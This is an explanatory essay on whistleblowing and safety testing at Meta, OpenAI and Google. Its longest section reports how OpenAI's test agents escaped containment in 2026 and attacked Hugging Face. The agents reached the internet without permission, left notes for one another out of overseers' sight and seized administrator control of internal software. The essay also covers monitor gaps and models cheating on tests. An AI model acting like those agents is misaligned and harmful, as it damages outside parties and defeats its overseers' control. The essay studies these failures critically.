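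Cayce Savage led Meta's research on young people in VR. Savage (2025), *Statement of Cayce Savage*, says that she began in 2022, eight years after Meta bought the headset maker Oculus, and was for a time the only researcher working on whether Meta's VR software was safe for children. She saw bullying and sexual approaches to children herself and heard about them from teenagers and parents. She could not tell senators what percentage of children experienced this, because Meta would not let her study it. If her account is accurate, the lack of a figure is not evidence that the harm was rare.

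Meta called the claims "nonsense" and said that critics had selected leaked documents to create a false narrative. It told Fox News that it had never had a blanket ban on research with young people, and that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies related to Reality Labs, its VR division, on subjects including youth safety. This answers only part of the complaint, because a company could approve that many studies and still remove the most revealing questions from them.

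Meta's lawyers may have had legitimate reasons for some of the cuts. US law restricts the collection of data on children under 13 without their parents' consent, and the states have accused Meta of breaking that law. Privacy rules might justify deleting a recording of a child, but they would be unlikely to require a researcher to leave the danger out of a report. The allegations are still unproven, but comparing drafts of the studies from before and after the legal review would settle many of them.

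### The lawsuits in late 2026

The Wall Street Journal's 2021 reports helped prompt an investigation by state attorneys general, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026). In 2023, more than 30 states jointly sued Meta in federal court, accusing it of designing features that addict children and of concealing the danger.

Juries reached the first verdicts in March 2026. In New Mexico, a jury found that Meta had misled users about young people's safety on its platforms and ordered it to pay $375 million. A judge later added $567 million for teenagers' mental health. A day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used social media compulsively as a child. Both companies said they would appeal, and Meta said that teenage mental health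 "cannot be linked to a single app", according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

In August, Meta agreed to pay 47 states $17 billion over ten years to settle their claims, ending the federal trial about a week after it began. *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Meta will owe 30% of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar safety features and pay a matching sum between them. The agreement limits the time children can spend on Instagram and Facebook each day and stops notifications during school hours. *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026) reports that New Mexico and Florida did not join the settlement. Meta was ordered to pay the $25 billion in October in a separate case, mainly about data privacy, and plans to appeal.

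At the end of October, Meta settled with two teenagers whose test case was about to go to trial in Los Angeles, leaving Snap, the owner of Snapchat, as the only defendant. Thousands of other lawsuits are pending. Meta denies that it designed its platforms to addict young people and says it stands by its record, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026).

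These results, especially the New Mexico verdict on what Meta told the public about safety, lend some support to the staff who raised concerns, but they do not settle the argument about prevalence. The federal case settled before a jury could decide it, and a settlement is not a finding of fact. In the New Mexico privacy case, jurors rejected the claim that Meta had made false statements about removing harmful content, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Hit With $25 Billion Penalty for Misleading Users*.

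Meta still measures prevalence, and its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announces that the company is starting to use AI to do so more accurately. More accurate prevalence figures will not show whether fewer 14-year-olds receive sexual messages from strangers. Under the August settlement, an independent auditor must assess how well Meta's new safety features work, and asking teenagers would be the surest way to do that.

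## The one-week safety test of GPT-4o in 2024

In the spring of 2024, OpenAI staff complained about a safety test before anyone knew its results, whereas Béjar already had figures for the harm he warned Meta about. OpenAI had set a May launch date for GPT-4o, which left about a week to test the finished model for catastrophic risks. Many employees expected the model to pass but objected to the rush.

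### The week before the launch

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, according to a July 2024 Washington Post report that the Sun Journal reprinted. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that some of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

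A representative of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said that a week was enough to complete the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed". He had expected this problem, and in April he and the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, agreed that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the new tests turned up anything alarming. The team rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

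A later article in Fortune, *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024), gives a harsher account. One source said the teams had nine days for the safety assessment, worked more than 20 hours a day and pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them, but this time she said the date could not change. OpenAI wanted to announce GPT-4o on 13 May, a day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI denies that competitors influence its release dates.

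According to Kahn and colleagues, the safety team's preliminary assessment was that GPT-4o was safe to launch, but the team had not finished or verified all its work by then. The preparedness representative said the tests were complete. The two accounts may differ over what counts as complete, since a team can run every test on its list and still not have time to check the results. The critics and the company's representative agree that the final tests took about a week.

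OpenAI also tested GPT‑4o outside that week. Its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes evaluations throughout development, with a final sweep before launch. More than 100 outside red-teamers also tested the model from early March to late June. They could continue after the launch because OpenAI had released only the text version and held back the new voice features. In rare cases during testing, the voice model began to imitate the user's own voice. In one recorded example, it shouted "No!" and then continued in a voice like the tester's. OpenAI built a filter that cuts off the conversation when this happens. Holding back the voice features was a sensible precaution, and it supports Held's claim that the company took safety seriously.

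### The dispute over persuasion

In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that a later analysis had put GPT-4o above OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's views or get them to do something. Kahn and colleagues independently confirmed parts of the story. Their source said that a safety researcher had discovered this after the launch and told others at the company that the model, which OpenAI had rated "medium" risk, might be "high" risk. OpenAI's framework at the time barred the company from releasing a model whose risk remained high after safeguards, so if the researcher was right, GPT-4o should not have been on the market.

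OpenAI replied that the higher ratings came from a methodological flaw in the later tests. That would settle the matter if true, but the company did not explain what the flaw was. It added that hundreds of millions of people had used the model safely. This argument is weak, because people whom a chatbot has talked into a false belief are unlikely to notice and complain.

The system card, which OpenAI published nearly three months after the launch, rates persuasion as borderline medium. Researchers measured how much GPT-4o's articles and chatbots changed people's opinions on political topics, and compared them with articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was not more persuasive than the writers overall, but it was in three of twelve comparisons, which put its rating just above the threshold for medium. These results are some evidence against a high rating, though the disputed result came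 from other tests.

The researcher's warning is still unproven. OpenAI could help settle the question by publishing the later tests and explaining the flaw, but it now has less reason to do so because it removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. Under the current framework, a high persuasion score would not stop a launch. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal.

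### What testers lose when time is short

Computers can run many evaluations at once, so a week may be enough to score a model on all of them, but much of the work that makes the scores trustworthy takes longer.

Testers need repeat runs because a model can fail a task on one attempt and succeed on the next. If it succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, testers who run ten attempts will miss the ability 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰), while those who run a hundred will miss it 13% of the time. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 63% of the problems in a coding interview for research staff with one attempt at each and 95% with a hundred. It failed all ten trials on a set of machine-learning tasks, but a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail all ten about 6% of the time.

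Testers also need time to draw out abilities that the model doesn't show at first. For the biology tests, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4o that answered dangerous questions without refusing. It then randomly assigned experts and novices to work with that version, the ordinary one or the internet alone. For a study like this, testers have to train a model, recruit people and mark their answers, and they may have to repeat some of that work if they find a mistake. In the hacking tests, GPT-4o often started sensibly but then stuck with a strategy that wasn't working. Building tools to get it past that point could take weeks.

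Surprising results need checking by hand. In a few trials of whether GPT-4o could set up another AI model on a remote computer, the automatic grader passed it. People who read the records found that GPT-4o had started a web server that looked right without running a model, so the passes were false alarms. An automatic grader can also fail a model that succeeded, and the same kind of check would then reveal a capability the grader had missed.

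Some effects take time to measure, however many people the company hires, so a rushed test can exaggerate a danger as well as miss one. For the voice version, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people on their party preferences and questioned them again a week later. Conversations with the AI shifted their preferences by 5.74% at first, but by only 0.82% after the week. If the researchers had been required to report immediately, they would have had only the larger figure, and the model would have seemed more persuasive than it was.

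Finally, reviewers need time to disagree. The preparedness team warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. A reviewer who doubts a result will normally want to see the raw records or ask for another run. If the launch is two days away, another run means a delay, and a vague doubt may not seem a good enough reason for one. The fallback plan helped, since the company could have launched the older version on the same date. But the plan applied only if the tests found something alarming, and an unclear result would probably not have qualified.

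None of this proves that the GPT-4o tests missed a danger. In the summer of 2024, two outside organisations, METR and Apollo Research, tested the released text model for risky autonomous abilities. Apollo thought GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. These tests give some reassurance about the launch, but they would have been more useful if they had been done before it.

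### The claim in lawsuits over users' deaths

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They alleged that the company had squeezed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week. The preparedness representative's account supports the one-week figure but not the claim that months of testing were planned, since he described a plan for a short test that he had discussed with executives in April. Internal schedules from early 2024 would show whether OpenAI had originally planned more.

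A longer test of the same kind would probably not have prevented such deaths. OpenAI's hurried evaluations covered cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons, persuasion and the model's ability to act on its own. They did not test how GPT-4o would respond to a suicidal teenager over several months, and OpenAI changed the model repeatedly after its launch.

In an early sign of a related problem, some users spoke to the model during testing as if they had a bond with it, and one told it, "This is our last day together." OpenAI said these cases seemed harmless but that it needed to study how the effects might develop over longer periods. Extra weeks before the launch would have helped only if somebody had used them to study these effects.

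### Leike's resignation and the exit agreements

Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, explained his resignation in posts on 17 May 2024, four days after the launch. "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," he wrote (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who left the same week, had led the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work into other groups. The company had promised 20% of its computing power to this kind of research but never delivered it, according to sources cited in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (2024).

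Leike wrote in his posts about resigning that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities "for quite some time", and a different team, Preparedness, ran the rushed evaluations. The posts don't show that he resigned in protest at the GPT-4o test, but his complaint fits what others said about the pace of work. William Saunders, a research engineer who had resigned in February, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. The preparedness representative, however, told the Post that his team had the full support of top executives.

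Kahn and colleagues reported that nearly half of OpenAI's safety researchers had resigned in the six months to October. Some of the remaining employees welcomed the departures, hoping for fewer conflicts without colleagues they considered too academic or too worried about safety. The departures may have reduced conflict, but when fewer employees worry about safety, there will also be fewer warnings.

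People who left had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that OpenAI's exit agreement banned former employees from criticising the company for life, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Willison quotes Piper's estimate that this was likely worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders, left without signing.

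Sam Altman apologised the next day. In a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should not have been in its documents and that he had not known about it. The company then promised not to cancel vested equity and to release former staff from agreements not to criticise OpenAI, unless OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise them. Outsiders could not easily tell whether everyone had been released, because anyone still bound could not say so.

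The threat of the provision could have silenced former employees even if, as Altman said, OpenAI never used it. This also makes the public record harder to interpret, because a former employee's silence before May 2024 could have meant that there was nothing to report or that speaking would have been too expensive.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, who still worked at Google DeepMind and was the only current employee to be named. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, as did two of its former employees. The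 AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have little obligation to share it. Employees could tell the public, but confidentiality agreements prevented them. Ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not illegal. The GPT-4o test is a good example, since OpenAI's promise to the White House to test its models was voluntary. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

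1. Companies should not use agreements to ban criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding money that people have already earned.
2. They should set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They should support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
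4. They should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth request is the hardest to accept because an employee who misreads a test result could publish secrets over a false alarm, and details of a dangerous ability could help someone misuse it. The signatories partly answered this objection by agreeing that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process, if one exists. Somebody would still have to judge whether the process was adequate and whether it had failed.

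The Decoder noted that OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline and had recently formed a Safety and Security Committee. Altman was a member of the committee, so a complaint about his decisions could have ended up with him. Legislators later included some of the letter's ideas in laws to protect whistleblowers.

### Testing time since 2024

Held told the Post that OpenAI would allow more time for testing in future, but did not say how many days. The company's next major model, o1, came out about two months later, on 12 September 2024. One source told Kahn and colleagues that some employees thought o1 was too inconsistent and not safe enough to release, and that Altman pushed for a quick launch to impress investors. The team that normally makes a model safer and more helpful before its release was still working on o1 in early October. Two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter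 and Paul Nakasone, defended the release, saying it had demonstrated rigorous evaluations.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time further, sometimes giving staff and outside testers only days to assess new models when they had once had months. One person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. That is better evidence of what a short test can miss than anything known about GPT-4o. The same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework and stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are existing models given extra training for a particular purpose. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he told his followers that he was happy overall to see the update,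 according to Fortune.

OpenAI has since shown that it will delay a launch. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it was delaying Astra while it strengthened its security, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and it released the model nearly four weeks later. The delay was longer than the final test of GPT-4o, but OpenAI did not present it as a minimum testing period for later models. OpenAI delayed Astra after its preliminary evaluations found a possible danger. The staff who wanted more time in May 2024 had no such finding and wanted the time to look for one.

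## The warnings before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026

The staff who objected to the hurried GPT-4o test feared it might miss dangers, but running a test can also be dangerous. Two years later, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) when the agents left their test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI employees had seen signs of trouble since late May, and two had told executives months before the attack that the company was not monitoring its tests properly.

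### What staff noticed and what they decided

Most of the public evidence about the staff's role comes from a technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. In the first observation, around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents left notes for one another, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. By then the agents had been leaving notes for two weeks.

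OpenAI does not name the team that noticed the behaviour or explain what it did next. The team may have warned the security staff and heard nothing back, or it may have treated the behaviour as a curiosity and told nobody. Early press coverage also omitted this observation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*, which covers OpenAI's talk at a security conference on 5 August, describes staff who failed to notice the misbehaviour for weeks.

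On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research systems. The alert reached responders, who traced the activity to agents in a hacking evaluation and found that the agents were using the message board and trying to move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI doesn't say whether they told anyone more senior, or whether any of them disagreed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists the May observation and the June alert among signs that the company "missed and failed to act on". For June, "failed to act on" is fair but "missed" is not, because the responders understood much of what was happening and let it continue.

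Late on 4 July, the agents' activity disabled a piece of internal software that the tests relied on. Another alert followed the next day, and responders opened a security incident. They found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of the software. The responders took it offline, installed a rebuilt version and reported the flaw to its maker. OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet a day later.

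According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at this point, or see why communication between the agents mattered. Responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and the internal team had seen it in May. Without this knowledge, the outage looked like a break-in through faulty software, and repairing the software was a reasonable response. If the leaders had known that agents in separate tests had been helping one another for weeks, they might have asked whether the agents would look for another way out.

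Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July the monitoring tool raised another alert about OpenAI's internal systems, and about five and a half hours later responders began stopping the hacking tests. They still saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, contacted Hugging Face again and learned that both companies were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI announced its part in the attack on 21 July.

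OpenAI discovered what its agents had done only because the victim made a public statement and OpenAI then got lucky with the stored files. The response on 19 July shows that staff could stop this kind of test within hours. They had the same power and a similar alert in June, but judged the activity less serious.

### What the record leaves out

None of these events clearly includes an alarm raised by an employee. The June alert came from software. An employee may have argued for stopping the tests, but nothing OpenAI has published shows that one did.

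Two days after the technical report came out, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that OpenAI had included essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The complaint is justified, because whether the decision of 27 June was careless or quite sensible depends on what the on-call staff believed and what instructions they had.

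OpenAI gave two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, more than a thousand agent transcripts but asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The May observation, the June alert and the outage all came before that period, so the investigators could study the agents' behaviour in detail but not how OpenAI's staff had handled the earlier signs.

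### The two employees' emails

The best evidence of an alarm is a New York Times article published on 29 September, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report that two employees emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The reporters saw the messages, so evidence of this warning doesn't depend on people's memories of what they said, unlike much of the dispute over the flattering ChatGPT update.

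According to the full article, which DT Next reprinted, executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models would come out on time. The employees say OpenAI added no security measures. They also say that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months and had asked about weaknesses in software the company used to manage day-to-day safety, but that executives dismissed the questions or acted too slowly. Employees said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions about security. The Times did not identify the executives who answered the emails.

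Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company was committed to safety, took concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development. His published comments do not deny or explain the answer executives gave about release dates. The Times disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. The lawsuit is a reason for some caution about what the newspaper chose to emphasize, but hardly a reason to doubt that the emails exist.

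Outsiders had initially received a similar reaction. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

Later evidence supports the two employees' warning about monitoring. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language article about a post that OpenAI published on 29 October, reports that the company admitted its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in the hacking evaluations where the incident began. The employees had described this kind of gap, though it isn't clear whether their emails concerned those particular evaluations. As far as the Times reveals, they did not predict that agents would attack another company.

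Better monitoring might well have helped. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with its new monitors running, and they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped. That was more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face, as Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* also reports. But OpenAI ran this replay itself after studying the incident for months, and has published no independent check of the result. New monitors should do well on a case their designers already know. An alert in June, two weeks before the break-in, did not help because staff let the test continue.

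### Why a capability score could not show the danger

A test of hacking skill counts how many tasks a model solves, so the score does not show what the model does to the computers around it while it works.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them, or 22%, and some may be impossible. Suppose one agent gives up on an impossible task, while another spends hours trying to break out of the test environment and still finds no answer. Both fail and get the same mark, although only the second has done anything dangerous. If the second agent had found a way to cheat, its score would have gone up.

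OpenAI had also turned off some of the models' safeguards to measure the most they could do, as is usual in tests for severe risks. This makes a test more dangerous to run the more accurately it measures dangerous skills. The risk in July depended on two things that ExploitGym didn't measure: how willing the agents were to break rules, and whether the barriers around them would hold.

After the attack, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often models try to break into surrounding systems during the hacking test. In early results, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software they have in ChatGPT. This risk can therefore be measured, but somebody first had to think of doing so. The team that saw agents reaching the internet in May was well placed to suggest such a test, but the technical report does not indicate whether it did.

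### Why launch checks did not apply

Companies arrange most of their safety checks around a model's release. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype, which OpenAI never intended to release and which only a few of its staff used. No executive therefore had to approve a launch, and no safety team could ask to delay one. OpenAI's monitoring of models' written reasoning had also concentrated on the coding agents that its employees used, rather than on research work.

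Such an arrangement rests on the assumption that a model cannot hurt the public before the public can use it, which is true only while the test environment contains the model. In June 2026, most outside critics were also thinking about later stages. For example, the Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI to evaluate models before broad internal use, a request that would not clearly have covered a prototype with a handful of users.

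A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part. OpenAI sells a version of it to customers, but staff were testing one with fewer safeguards. Checks on the commercial version would therefore have covered a safer system.

The law may have a similar gap. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents promptly. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins when a company puts a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the prototype. OpenAI has since promised to run alignment evaluations throughout a model's life, including on models it uses only internally.

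### The new rules for escalation

In the August technical report, OpenAI announced changes to how staff report and respond to signs of misaligned behaviour. It is drawing up a list of behaviours that employees must escalate, and will rank them by severity. The list includes attempts to get past security barriers and unauthorised coordination between agents. Both occurred in May, so under these rules the internal team would have had to report what it saw whether or not it thought the matter was serious.

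A second change sets time limits for responding to alerts. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If on-call staff cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a system that would stop a test automatically if nobody answered the page.

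Under the new pausing rule, staff need a good reason to continue an evaluation. In June the on-call team seems to have looked for a good enough reason to stop and not found one. The rule could still fail if people who think some odd behaviour is harmless record the alert as false and move on. The triggers are meant to prevent this by taking part of the judgement away from them.

False alarms also disrupt research. Suppose that the monitors page staff 40 times a month and that two of the alerts are real. If staff can clear 30 of the 38 false alerts in half an hour, they will have to pause ten runs, eight of them unnecessarily. Those pauses are probably worth it to avoid another attack on an outside company. But researchers who keep losing work to needless pauses will pressure the people who answer the pages, who may become quicker to call an alert false after a few months.

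Finally, OpenAI plans to clarify who may pause or end a test, isolate systems, notify other companies and approve a restart. The power to approve a restart may matter most, because someone allowed the hacking evaluations to resume on 7 July, two days after responders discovered that agents had taken over internal software. OpenAI has not said who allowed this or what that person knew. On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* added a procedure for investigating and disclosing misaligned behaviour, along with reports on six cases.

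The rules were soon tested on 20 September, when a model in a training run got onto the internet. OpenAI reported that its monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the run then continued for two hours before anyone stepped in, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If he is right, OpenAI had fixed the delay in noticing, but its staff took far longer than 30 minutes to act on a genuine alert. OpenAI afterwards paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models, and it soon shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had security concerns.

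### The dismissal of three safety employees

OpenAI's new procedure covers problems that employees notice as well as those that monitors flag, so it works only if employees are willing to speak up. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

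Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni gives a similar reason for his own dismissal and denies sharing company secrets. Wang says OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email through access that it had given her for recruiting and that she had asked it to remove. In a joint letter on 8 October, the three warned that their dismissals were making current employees afraid to speak.

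OpenAI says the three fired employees broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and it denies punishing them for raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also agreed with the recommendations in their letter, which include continued work with outside researchers. OpenAI has not disclosed what each employee did, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Even if every dismissal was justified, employees who do not know the reasons may conclude that it is risky to discuss an incident with the people OpenAI has invited to investigate it.

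### Judging the early signs in hindsight

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web reported in its headline that the signals could have prevented the attack, but OpenAI did not say that. Staff who responded earlier might still have missed the second way out that the agents found in July.

The agents' notes in May look more like the start of an attack in hindsight than they did to staff at the time, who saw them among many other oddities. Models often look for shortcuts during tests, and most of the cheating that OpenAI finds is looking up answers on public websites or in old versions of files. A fair judgment of the June decision would depend on how many similar alerts the on-call staff had handled that year and how many had turned out to be harmless, but OpenAI has not published those numbers.

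In the California lawsuit, filed on 16 November, Bonta claims that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. These were not 80 successful attacks, and some may have happened after July. If many came earlier, they would help explain why the staff were not more alarmed, since people get used to minor breaches that do no visible harm (sociologists call this the normalisation of deviance). They would also make it harder for OpenAI to claim that the attack came as a surprise.

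Bonta and OpenAI disagree about whether the attack was foreseeable. Bonta argues that it was, because OpenAI knowingly ran dangerous models in a flawed test environment, according to TRT Haber's Turkish report *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. He also accuses the company of ignoring warning signs, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese summary of NBC's coverage. OpenAI has described the incident as the result of a rare and unexpected combination of events. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the attack mainly as a security problem and only later understood how much the models' misaligned behaviour had contributed. No court has yet tested Bonta's allegations.

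In late May, a reasonable person could have thought the agents' notes harmless, though the unauthorised internet access was more serious because the test was safe only if the agents stayed contained. The June decision is harder to defend, as the responders knew that agents were probing the network and a pause would have done little harm. By 5 July the danger was clear even without hindsight, because the responders had found that agents under test had seized administrator-level control of company software. OpenAI resumed the same kind of test two days later. The lawsuit may bring out the internal messages from those two days, which would show whether anyone objected.

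## Google's Bard and Microsoft's image generator

The OpenAI staff who let a hacking evaluation continue in June 2026 understood much of what the agents were doing. Google and Microsoft had been in a similar position in 2023. Google released Bard, its competitor to ChatGPT, after two of its reviewers advised against it. Microsoft kept an image generator on the market while one of its engineering managers complained about the pictures it made. Employees had already reported the faults, so neither company needed a better test to find them.

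### What Google's testers thought of Bard

In 2020 Google judged an earlier chatbot, Meena, too risky to release. It became bolder after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and it announced Bard the following February. About 80,000 Google employees tried Bard before the public did, according to Fortune (2023).

Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, quotes screenshots of internal discussions among Google employees who tested Bard before its launch. One tester called Bard "a pathological liar". Another asked it how to land a plane and regularly got advice that would have led to a crash, and a third thought its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February, an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch."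 Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many of them agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

The testers' comments were impressions and don't show how often Bard gave dangerous advice. Testers who had an uneventful chat also had less reason to write about it. Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. That may be true, but a safer chatbot can still give a diver fatal advice. Neither Bloomberg nor the New York Times, which investigated the launch separately, reported that anyone was harmed by following Bard's answers.

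### The reviewers' recommendation

In March 2023, two members of Google's Responsible Innovation group, which was responsible for upholding the company's AI principles, submitted a risk evaluation of Bard. They recommended blocking the release because they believed Bard was not ready, despite its safeguards, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, Communications Today's reprint of the Times article. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that Jen Gennai, the group's director, removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

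Gennai gives a different account of her changes. She told the Times she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms". She told Bloomberg that the launch wasn't solely her decision and that she passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. They approved a limited experimental launch with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google said it had limited the release because of these internal debates, so by the company's account the objections had some effect.

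Neither article quotes Gennai as denying that she removed the recommendation. The disagreement is over how severe the edited document made the risks sound, and she could have added risks to the list while softening the description of others. The edits matter because leaders who saw only the edited version would not have learned from it that both reviewers wanted to stop the launch. They may have known anyway, since the objections to Bard were known inside Google, but neither article establishes this.

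### What the "experiment" label changed

Gennai told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed. On this view, they could list the risks, but only senior leaders could decide whether to accept them. Calling Bard an experiment therefore ruled out the reviewers' main conclusion, whatever evidence they had. The reviewers already had little formal power. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of Google's products were almost entirely voluntary, except in some fixed categories such as cloud products and research on children or biometrics.

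Google was also relaxing its standards for launches at about this time. It scored products' readiness in several categories. Bloomberg reports that in December 2022 Gennai told her group that child safety still had to reach 100%, but that for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough instead of 99%. A chatbot that scored 84% on fairness would then pass, whereas under the 99% standard a manager who wanted to launch it would have to overrule the result. Bloomberg does not give Bard's scores or confirm that Google adopted the lower figure. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, which draws on interviews with 11 current and former employees, also reports that the company relaxed its requirements for releasing experimental AI tools to smaller groups.

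There is a reasonable case for experimental launches, since a small release limits the damage and the first users find faults that employees would not. Google capped the length of conversations with Bard, and its *3 emerging practices for responsible generative AI* describes a button that helped users check Bard's answers with a web search. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, warned employees on the day of the launch that "things will go wrong".

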